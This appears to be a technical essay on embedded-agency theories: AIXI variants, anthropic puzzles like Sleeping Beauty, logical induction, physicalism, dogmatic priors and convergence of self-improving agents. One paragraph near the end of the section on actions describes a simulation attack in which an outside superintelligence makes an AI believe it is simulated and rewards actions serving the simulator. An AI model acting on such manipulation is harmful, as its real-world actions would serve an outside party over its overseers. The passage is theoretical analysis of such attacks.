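Philosophers have two well-known rules for such cases. The self-sampling assumption leaves each world's probability unchanged and divides it equally among that world's observers, which gives 50%. The self-indication assumption also multiplies each world's probability by its number of observers, which gives 99%. A universal prior can match either rule or neither.

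Hutter's own way of finding the Sun can lead to the 99% answer. A star's place in the list costs 75 bits whether or not anybody like the agent lives there. If the two worlds have equally many stars, and 100 stars in one of them have a copy of the agent, each copy is as cheap to point to as the single copy in the other world. If the crowded world also has 100 times as many stars, each address costs 6.6 bits more, and the probability falls back to 50%. With addresses of this kind, what matters is how densely the copies fill their world. (This follows from Hutter's rule; he does not discuss copies.)

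In the table's second row, one copy might be in a place that is easy to describe, such as the first room anyone built. An agent that knew it was in the crowded world would then assign a probability of about 50% to being in the first room and about 0.5% to being in each other room. Self-sampling would assign 1% to every room.

Hutter argues that his approach improves on the usual self-sampling because it doesn't require defining an observer. He assumes that one's position is a random sample from all computable universes and all locations in them, including lifeless ones. From this he derives a version of Occam's razor: one is most likely in a universe equivalent to the simplest one that fits the past. But to keep the proof simple, he considers only observers who see their entire universe. The proof therefore supports penalizing a universe for its complexity, but doesn't determine how much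 to penalize a location inside it.

### Reflective AIXI and the anthropic puzzles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has collected puzzles about reasoning from one's own existence, which philosophers call anthropic reasoning. One can work out what reflective AIXI would believe in them by counting bits, but only after assuming how its hypotheses encode locations. (The verdicts in this part are inferences of that kind.)

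In one puzzle, a machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one room with a black-bearded man inside. On heads it creates two rooms, one with a black-bearded man and one with a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, and everyone knows the setup. Suppose it takes one bit to specify the result of the toss and, on heads, another to specify which room one is in. The tails room then has a probability of 1/2, and the two heads rooms have 1/4 each. When the lights come on and the agent sees that his beard is black, he rules out the white-bearded man's room, and the probability of tails rises to 2/3. Under self-indication, the probability of tails would instead start at 1/3 and rise to 1/2.

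Another puzzle concerns Adam and Eve, who know that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. A serpent tells them that a pregnancy is extremely unlikely, because it would make them the first two of billions of people, which would be an astonishing coincidence. In Eve's place, reflective AIXI would reject this argument. It considers only locations that match its entire history, and that history already shows that it is Eve. Specifying Eve's location takes the same number of bits whether or not she has descendants, so reflective AIXI's estimate of the chance of pregnancy depends only on biology.

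The case is harder if the agent could be one of the copies it is about to create. Suppose an agent sits in a room with a button that gives 1 point to whoever presses it. If the original agent presses it, a machine builds 100 copies of the room and the agent, with the same memories up to the moment before the press, and the original later loses 10 points. A copy that presses its button gets the point and loses nothing. If p is the probability of being the original, the expected value of pressing is 1 − 10p.

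Suppose it costs no more to point to a copy than to the original. If the agent's policy is to press, there are 101 equally likely locations, p is 1/101, and pressing is worth about 0.9. If its policy is to leave the button alone, there are no copies, p is 1, and pressing would be worth −9. Both policies are therefore consistent, and the reflective oracle determines which one the agent follows, as it determined the side of the road for the two drivers. If each copy instead costs 6.6 extra bits, p is 1/2 even for an agent that presses. Pressing is then worth −4, and only leaving the button alone is consistent. (This ignores hypotheses in which the original acts out of character, which have some weight in a universal mixture.)

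### What time it is

An agent whose memory the world can alter may be unsure of the time as well as the place. It has only its present memory m, which might arise at many different steps. Orseau and Ring start with an agent that takes no actions and define the probability of being in state m at an unknown time as

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t$$

Here w_q is the prior weight of world q, q_t is the memory that q produces at step t, γ_t is the weight of that step, and Γ is the sum of all the step weights. Every step at which a world would produce the memory counts toward that world. Early steps must count for more, since equal weights over infinitely many steps would have an infinite sum.

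One of their examples compares two worlds. The first produces the same memory m at every step, so m has a probability of 1. The second runs through all possible memories, each exactly once, so if m comes up at step T, its probability is only γ_T/Γ. With weights that start at 1/2 and halve at each step, that probability is 1/1,024 if m comes up at step 10. An agent with memory m that had considered the two worlds equally likely should then favour the first by 1,024 to one.

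The formula can be applied to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely is it that the coin landed heads? If the two days have equal weight, heads has a total weight of 1 and tails has 2, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If Tuesday has half of Monday's weight, tails has a total of 1.5, so the probability of heads is 1/2.5, or 40%.

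The answer can also change with the number of bits needed to specify the day. If only the tails world needs an extra bit, the probability of heads is 1/2. If the heads world needs that bit too, the probability is 1/3. If a program reads the first awakening by default and needs 5 extra bits to skip to the second, the probability is about 49%. Philosophers have long argued over whether the right answer is 1/2 or 1/3, and with a universal prior this becomes a dispute about which encoding to choose. Reflective AIXI doesn't settle it, because it is defined only for histories that grow, and the experimenters' drug shortens the agent's history.

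Orseau and Ring find that actions make the problem much worse. To choose an action, the agent must predict what it will do once it has its next memory. But at that point it won't know what its previous memory was, so it must consider every state that could have led there, and what it would have done in each. Those choices depend on further predictions, so the calculation never ends. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its past.

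They propose to stop the regress by treating all possible sequences of past actions as equally likely. If A is the set of actions and N_{q,t}(m) is the number of action sequences of length t after which world q produces m, the probability becomes

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_t\frac{\gamma_t}{|A|^t}\,N_{q,t}(m)$$

One of their test cases is a "copycat" world, which writes the agent's past actions into its memory. Suppose the agent chooses between 0 and 1, and its memory holds 20 ones. Only one of about a million action sequences produces this memory, so the copycat world loses a factor of a million. Yet an agent that always chooses 1 would be certain to have this memory at step 20 in the copycat world. The formula ends the regress by discarding what the agent knows about its own policy. (The objection is an inference from the formula.)

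Orseau and Ring think their solution may be the best available, but they suspect that there may be "no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities". They have good reason to suspect this, because the answer depends on how one weights time. They mention an alternative that counts only the first occurrence of a memory, and in Sleeping Beauty that change alone would move the probability of heads from 1/3 to 1/2.

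Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, offers a more unified answer by combining Hutter's address with space-time embedding. He also replaces the stream of percepts with the whole state of the agent's brain, because damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from the eyes stay the same. The agent doesn't know its position in the sequence of states, so Leuenberger gives simpler positions more weight. He shows that the probability of finding oneself in a state a then equals the universal probability of a, up to a constant factor.

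This combines the description lengths of the world and the address into one number, the length of the shortest program that outputs the state. Leuenberger also derives that an agent in state a should weight the welfare of a mind in state b by roughly 2^(−K(b|a)), where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that computes b from a. An agent should therefore care most about minds similar to its own. But a constant factor could easily be larger than 100, enough to reverse the verdict about the crowded world. Leuenberger gives no rule for choosing actions, and expects readers to reconcile choice with a predetermined sequence of states as they do elsewhere in science.

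### Theories that need no address

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the bridge transform checks whether a universe runs the agent's program G. Both the crowded world and the other one run it, so each keeps its probability of 1/2, with no penalty for picking out a particular copy. No hypothesis corresponds to being copy 17, because every copy runs the same program on the same input. Kosoy and Appel see this as an advantage over AIXI, which incurs about the same penalty for reading its percepts off a robot as off a clump of dust in space.

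Under physicalism, the theory that posits Hutter's absurd string also has no influence on the agent's choices, because the string's bits would be the same whatever G returned. A universe that ran G on every possible input would have little influence either, since almost everything would happen to some copy of the agent whatever the agent chose.

The number of copies can still matter through the loss function. For a selfish agent whose copies have different experiences, Kosoy and Appel let the best-off copy determine the loss. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary, although the monotonicity principle does require that adding copies never make things worse. In the example with the button, a selfish physicalist presses. If G returns "press", the original ends up with −9, but the 100 copies end up with 1 each, and the best-off copy has more than the 0 it would get otherwise. Location costs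 play no part in this decision. (Kosoy and Appel do not discuss the example.)

In space-time embedding, a designer writes the starting program into a place she has chosen at the first step, so the program's location is part of the definition. If the world later copies the program, the designer scores the results with her utility function. She should install a program that presses the button if she adds up the points of all the copies, and one that does not if she cares only about the original machine.

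If nobody placed the agent, the question of where and when it is arises again. Orseau and Ring ask which worlds are most likely to have generated a given string of bits that happens to be an intelligent agent. They don't try to answer this, but they say their framework can at least express the question, whereas the traditional one assumes that the agent exists from the start. Hibbard objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that their framework has no rule for working out ρ from observations, because it doesn't assume that the agent observes anything. A program that starts running in an unknown place would need such a rule.

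A logical inductor has no opinion about its location unless somebody adds a sentence about it to the language. Even then, if identical copies never observe a difference, deduction never settles the sentence "this is copy 17", and the criterion leaves its price almost entirely open. The copies can't disagree about the price either, because they all run the same algorithm on the same inputs. (This applies the general results on undecided sentences.)

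### When the answer changes an action

Many of these disagreements are about credences alone. Suppose all 100 copies have the same options and receive the same payoffs. Every copy will then do the same thing, and the best action is the same in every room, so it makes no difference whether an agent thinks it has a 1% or a 50% chance of being in the first room.

A bet on which world is real does make a difference. Suppose every copy can buy a ticket that pays $1 in the crowded world and nothing in the other. An agent that applies a 6.6-bit penalty to each copy will pay up to 50 cents, as will the selfish physicalist, while an agent that applies no penalty will pay up to 99 cents. A designer who considers the two worlds equally likely but adds up all the copies' winnings should install a program that pays up to 99 cents, because the ticket pays out 100 times in the crowded world. An observer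 who saw only the purchases could not tell her program from an agent that was 99% sure of being in the crowded world.

Locations that are easy to describe can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose the agent knows that it is in the crowded world and that there is a fire in the first room, but can't see or smell it. Leaving means a loss of 0.1, and staying in the first room means a loss of 1, so the agent should leave if its probability of being in that room is above 10%. If all the rooms are equally easy to describe, the probability is 1%, and the agent stays. If the first room is easier to describe, as in the table, the probability is about 50%, and the agent leaves. All the other copies leave too, for a total loss of 10 to prevent a loss of 1. The selfish physicalist stays because its best-off copy is in no danger.

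In Sleeping Beauty, the decision rule matters as much as the credence. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each awakening, he offers another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. He adds a few cents in her favor to each bet. If Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 and treats her choice at the other awakening as fixed, as a causal decision theorist does, she accepts every bet. She then loses about $5 either way, because she loses $15 and wins $10 on heads, and wins $15 and loses $20 on tails. An evidential decision theorist with the same credence declines the later bets, because she expects to make the same choice at both awakenings and would lose $20 on tails. A causal decision theorist who gives heads a probability of 1/3 also declines them.

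Outsiders could influence an agent that gives less weight to hypotheses in which its location takes longer to describe. Kosoy and Appel describe a superintelligence in another universe that simulates an AI system's surroundings and makes the simulation's location very easy to describe. An agent like AIXI might then become almost certain that it was in the simulation. At a chosen moment, the simulation could start to reward an action that served the simulator's interests, and the agent would take that action in the real world too. Kosoy and Appel think such attacks remain possible against a physicalist agent, but since that agent doesn't penalize hypotheses for how long its location takes to describe, the simulator can't gain an overwhelming advantage by making the description shorter.

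## Is there a single embedded limit?

A selfish physicalist presses the button that creates 100 copies of itself, while a designer who cares only about the original machine installs a program that doesn't press it. Conflicts like this came up in all three tests. They might mean that every theory describes the same ideal imperfectly, or that there is no such ideal. The answer depends partly on which of three things "limit" means in "embedded limit".

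A limit can be the maximum of a scale. AIXI is a limit in this sense because no agent has a higher universal intelligence. Orseau and Ring's best starting program is also a limit in this sense. Kosoy and Appel's score for physicalist agents has no obvious maximum.

A limit can also be what a sequence approaches, as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approach 1. A logical inductor's prices approach their limits as it gets more time to compute. The search for a reflective oracle likewise settles on one as it works through longer and longer tables of answers.

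Finally, a limit can be where a process of change ends up. If agents that keep improving themselves all came to reason in the same way, that way of reasoning would be their limit.

In chess, one would expect all three meanings to coincide. Perfect play gets the best result the rules allow, a program that searches further ahead approaches perfect play, and there would be no reason for a program that kept improving itself to stop short of it. But a chess program is outside the game it plays, and for agents embedded in their world the three meanings can differ. Suppose a world gives a starting program of ℓ bits a utility of 1 − 2^(−ℓ). Utility approaches 1 as programs get longer but never reaches it, so no program is best. Under Orseau and Ring's length limit there is a best program, but it is different for each limit, and these programs need not resemble one another.

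### Designing, believing and choosing

Some of the theories may not be rivals, because they do different jobs. Space-time embedding guides a designer, logical induction describes how an agent forms beliefs, and physicalism or Wyeth's evidential agent describes how it chooses. If so, a designer could combine them by installing a program that forms its beliefs by logical induction and then applies one of the two rules for choosing.

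The designer's part is compatible with the rest because Orseau and Ring place no restriction on how the winning program works. The program might be an approximate logical inductor or a physicalist agent.

Belief and choice are harder to fit together. An agent that chooses by conditional probabilities needs accurate ones even for actions it does not take, and the example of the unopened box showed that a logical inductor need not supply them. Physicalism has a different problem with the inductor, which assigns single probabilities. By the earlier calculation, nearly every program would then count as running. Oesterheld and colleagues' agents avoid both problems only because they estimate rewards directly instead of using the inductor's beliefs.

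Several theories also compete for the same role. Reflective AIXI and Wyeth's evidential agent can consult the same oracle and still make different choices against an exact copy of themselves. Giving theories separate roles therefore removes the conflict between the designer's theory and the others, but not the conflicts among the others.

### Four premises for a single limit

A case for a single limit needs four premises:

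1. Some standard of success applies to agents without requiring a boundary between agent and world.
2. Something meets that standard.
3. Whatever meets it is unique, apart from differences that wash out over time.
4. Embedded agents that keep improving themselves approach it.

Legg and Hutter's score requires a boundary between the agent and the world, because it adds up rewards that reach the agent through a channel. Orseau and Ring instead apply a utility function to what the world contains, and Kosoy and Appel use a loss that depends on which computations the universe runs. Neither of these needs a channel, so some standards don't require a boundary.

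The reward channel was useful, however, because it let a single number measure success in every environment, including chess and poker. Without it, somebody has to supply a utility function. In the Game of Life, the best program for keeping a heart pattern intact may be useless for filling the grid with live cells. There would then be one ideal agent for each goal. That claim is still interesting, because a single procedure might turn any goal into an agent.

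A standard also presupposes some amount of computing power. The theory of reflective AIXI can show why an agent with an oracle is well designed, but not whether a robot with an ordinary processor is. Space-time embedding and Russell's bounded optimality cover the robot, because they compare only programs that the robot's world or machine can run. This is an advantage, since an embedded standard ought to cover weak agents, but both standards need somebody to supply a distribution over worlds.

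### An ideal agent that doubts it is ideal

With a length limit, there are only finitely many starting programs, so at least one has the highest score. It is less clear that such an agent could understand itself. An objection posted on a forum in 2025 concerns any agent defined as having the highest score on some simple scale.

Suppose an agent defined as the highest scorer among all possible agents asks what produced it. The obvious process would list every possible agent, calculate their scores and pick the best, but nothing inside the world has the resources to do that. The agent concludes that a messier process produced it, and that its behaviour almost certainly doesn't match a neat mathematical definition. This reasoning seems sound, but its conclusion is false for this agent. An agent defined as a maximizer should therefore think it vanishingly unlikely that such an agent exists. On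 this view, which its proposer admitted was informal, embedded agents are never ideal, and researchers should study which good-enough agents physical processes can produce.

One reply is that the world may be rich enough to run the search. Theorists who give AIXI unlimited resources can give its world unlimited resources too. This works for reflective AIXI, since a program with access to the oracle can compute its policy, so a process in that world could build the agent. This reply doesn't help in a world without oracles.

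Another reply distinguishes the ideal from the objects that approximate it. Arithmetic is exact, and a pocket calculator physically carries it out. The ideal agent could likewise be an abstract computation, and the robot a device that estimates what that computation would choose. The computation would have to be simple enough for the robot to reason about, and literal Solomonoff induction probably isn't.

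This second reply nearly places the agent outside the world again. It is easier to reconcile with physicalism than with the other theories, because physicalism already identifies the agent with a program. But a robot that only approximates the program may not count as running it.

The objection also has a simpler weakness. Someone who holds the winning lottery ticket but hasn't heard the result should believe she has lost. Her reasoning is sound, although her conclusion is false. Likewise, an agent could be ideal and still be right to think it improbable that it is. If the best starting program has 1,000 bits, a process that wrote bits at random would have only a 2^(−1,000) chance of producing it.

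So the objection leaves open whether an ideal embedded agent exists, but it suggests that such an agent wouldn't know it was ideal. This counts against planning as AIXI does, by assuming that it will always choose well.

### An ideal for every prior

AIXI itself is not unique, because its prior depends on the choice of universal machine. This matters little for prediction. If one machine can imitate another with a translation program of c bits, changing machines lengthens each hypothesis by at most c bits, so the extra errors have a fixed bound however long the sequence is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no comparable guarantee holds for an agent's actions.

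They start with any computable policy, for example to sit in a corner and keep pressing a button. They then construct a world ν that behaves like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows this policy, and gives it no reward ever again once it does anything else. From these they form a new mixture

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is a legitimate universal prior, because every hypothesis with positive weight in ξ still has positive weight. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no evidence can change their relative weights, and the weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).

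With ε = 0.1, that weight is about 91%. Leaving the corner is therefore worth at most about 0.09 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The agent stays as long as it expects more than 0.1 from the button, even if the rest of the room would bring 1. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. If the prior makes AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI earns 1/3 on average, less than the 1/2 it would earn by guessing at random.

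The universal intelligence score can't determine which AIXI is the right one, because the score also depends on the choice of universal machine. An AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal machine under which it scores within ε of the maximum.

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes an AIXI with a lifetime of m steps indifferent between all policies. Their machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions. Every scrambling has the same weight, so the probability of each percept doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

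Excluding such machines as unnatural would require a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found one. The indifference machine does look contrived, because its shortest program is longer than m bits. Markus Müller looked for a general definition in 2010 by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with probabilities that depended on the length of the translation programs. He hoped the process would have a stable distribution over machines, but it has none.

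One could instead accept only machines that a chosen reference machine can imitate with a short program, and that can imitate it in return. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the choice to the reference machine. It would also let simple dogmas through. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 extra bits to imitate the reference machine. In the other direction, the translation has to describe little more than the reference machine, ε and the dogma, and "do nothing" is a very short dogma. (The point about simple dogmas follows from their bounds.)

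### Standards that don't depend on the prior

Pareto optimality would avoid the problem because it uses no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too. Suppose a rival policy first differs from a given policy after a certain history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and no reward otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

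Another standard requires success only in the long run. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds deliberate exploration to Bayesian planning, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine defines its prior. AIXI does not meet this standard. But an agent can meet it by walking into a trap, where even the best policy earns little reward, and BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward.

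The prior's influence does disappear in one large class of worlds, called ergodic Markov decision processes. In these worlds the agent can always return to any state, and a Bayesian agent whose planning horizon keeps growing ends up acting optimally. Embedded agents can't rely on this condition, because it fails in any world where an anvil can destroy the agent.

### The same problem in the embedded theories

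Space-time embedding depends even more heavily on the choice of distribution, because its worlds can read the agent's code. Take any distribution ρ and any starting program P. Construct a second distribution that matches ρ if the designer installs P and otherwise gives a utility of 0 forever. Now give this one a weight of 10/11 and ρ a weight of 1/11. Every program other than P scores at most 1/11, so P is the best program if it scores more than 1/11 under ρ. (This adapts the dogmatic prior to Orseau and Ring's definition; they do not discuss it.)

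Beliefs about oneself don't remove the problem either. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a universal prior can put almost all its weight on universes in which both players of a prisoner's dilemma follow the same policy. An agent with this prior is nearly certain that its opponent will match it, so it cooperates. Another universal prior could put almost all its weight on universes with unrelated players, and an agent with that prior would defect, at least at first.

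Reflective AIXI requires a choice of oracle as well as a prior. Meulemans and colleagues fix the prior of their reflective universal inductor, but they don't know whether each prior determines only one inductor. Different logical inductors converge to the same probability for every theorem, but they may converge to different probabilities for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

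The limit may be a family of ideals, with a member for every goal, prior and oracle. A single definition would cover them all, but they could behave in almost any way. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a universal prior under which following that policy is the only optimal choice. We can therefore predict almost nothing about what an agent will do from knowing only that it is an AIXI for some prior.

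### Would improving agents converge?

Self-improvement might narrow the family. Kosoy has conjectured that the space of possible minds contains an "attractor submanifold", a type of mind that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become, and physicalism is her best guess about what that type is. A submanifold is, roughly, a smooth curve or surface inside a larger space, so minds could converge on it and still end up at different points. Even if the conjecture is true, advanced minds could have very different priors and goals.

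One reason to expect some convergence is that mistakes make it harder for an agent to achieve its goals, so an agent that notices its mistakes has a reason to correct them. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* considers whether agents tend to become more rational in this way. If they do, an agent that follows fixed moral rules would turn into one that judges actions by their consequences. The post tentatively concludes that imperfectly rational agents only sometimes seek to become more rational. A commenter was less ready to dismiss convergence, and argued that a strategy that relies on its absence needs strong arguments against it or a technical way to prevent it. The commenter added that a system with no such tendency might still be capable enough for somebody to use it to build a more rational one.

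However, an agent corrects only what it considers a mistake. Suppose an agent with prior ξ can adopt a different prior ξ′. Write π*_ξ for the best policy under ξ and V_ξ for expected reward under ξ. By definition,

$$V_{\xi}(\pi^*_{\xi})\;\geq\;V_{\xi}(\pi^*_{\xi'})$$

so by its present beliefs the agent never gains from the exchange. Consider the agent in the corner. It calculates that with a more open-minded prior it would leave the corner and probably never earn anything again, so it declines. More computing power only makes it better at this calculation. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent similarly keeps its goals. (Their theorem concerns goals; the step from goals to priors follows from the inequality.)

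Competition could eliminate some priors, since an agent whose prior keeps it in one corner may lose its resources to others. But which priors survive would depend on the actual world and on which agents happened to compete in it. Competition might therefore produce a limit for one world, but not a single ideal for all worlds.

Physicalism has another problem as an attractor. An agent that wants a simulation of pain to stop would have to give up that goal to obey Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle, but a realistic agent refuses to give up its goals. A participant in the discussion of their theory suggested that evolution made people desperate to escape some kinds of suffering as a crude safeguard, and that this preference would probably not survive unlimited reflection. That may explain where the preference came from, but it gives someone who has it no reason to abandon it. Ogren's repaired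 transform avoids the problem because it lets physicalists have such goals.

Convergence in structure is more plausible than convergence in behaviour. *What Capable Agents Must Know* summarizes selection theorems from a 2026 conference paper, which show that any capable agent must have certain features, including a model of the world and a belief-like memory. Agents can share these features and still differ in their priors.

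### Do the theories converge?

The theories themselves may be converging. Meulemans and colleagues list requirements for a good Bayesian theory of embedded universal intelligence. The theory must specify classes of policies, environments and universes that include all the computable ones. Combining any policy in its class with any environment in its class must produce a universe in the class of universes. The class of policies must also include the policy of an agent that uses a universal mixture over these universes.

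Having several agents adds the requirement that, when the policies of some are fixed, the others still face an environment in the class. AIXI and joint AIXI fail this requirement because they are harder to compute than their own hypotheses.

Two constructions meet all the requirements, one with a reflective oracle and the other with a reflective universal inductor. They differ in several ways:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
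|---|---|---|
| What one can ask | How likely any given program is to output 1 | How likely the inductor itself considers the next bit |
| Programs that never produce an output | The oracle assigns their probability to outputs arbitrarily | They add nothing to the prediction |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
| Planning | Over an infinite future | A limited number of steps ahead |

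Meulemans and colleagues leave combining the advantages of both to later work. The requirements don't single out one ideal, since two different constructions meet them. They allow any prior that one can approximate from below and more than one rule for choosing actions. They also don't cover self-modification or changes that the environment makes to the agent's policy, so an agent could satisfy all of them and still fail the first of the three tests. Meulemans and colleagues wrote the requirements largely to capture the faults of AIXI and joint AIXI and to motivate their own theory, so one would expect their theory to meet them.

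Wyeth and this group independently arrived at the same central idea, a joint distribution over actions and percepts with a grain of truth. This is better evidence for a single limit, although both had started from AIXI, reflective oracles, and Demski and Garrabrant's survey.

Wyeth has offered the opinion, without proof, that the reflective universal inductor lies about halfway between his own predictor rOSI and logical induction. Programs in the reflective inductor's universes can query its probabilities, much as sentences in Garrabrant and colleagues' market can refer to the market's prices. But the reflective inductor's probabilities already take into account everything its hypotheses will ever compute, whereas a logical inductor has to set its prices before it has finished computing. Nobody has yet built a theory that bridges the remaining gap between the two.

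The theories are also formally linked. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and therefore shares its maximal universal intelligence. Their proof assumes that the agent is sensible off-policy, but Meulemans and colleagues have since shown that this assumption fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the kind of prior a universal agent uses. They avoid the assumption by letting their own agents plan further ahead as time passes.

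Wyeth's argument that joint AIXI and Self-AIXI can have priors that agree up to a constant factor is weaker evidence than it seems. The dogmatic prior ξ′ also agrees with ξ up to a constant factor, and yet one agent may sit in the corner while the other explores the room. (Each mixture gives the other a positive weight, so neither can assign a history more than a fixed multiple of what the other assigns.)

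Most of the other links connect an embedded theory with an older, dualist one. A logical inductor's limit prices predict at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture, up to a constant, and physicalism agrees with the dualist theory in universes that divide neatly into agent and environment. These results don't imply that the embedded theories agree with one another where AIXI fails. Infinitely many smooth curves pass through the factorials 1, 2, 6 and 24, and mathematicians single out the gamma function only by adding a condition on the curve's shape. Theorists of embedded agency have not agreed on a similar condition for singling out one extension of AIXI.
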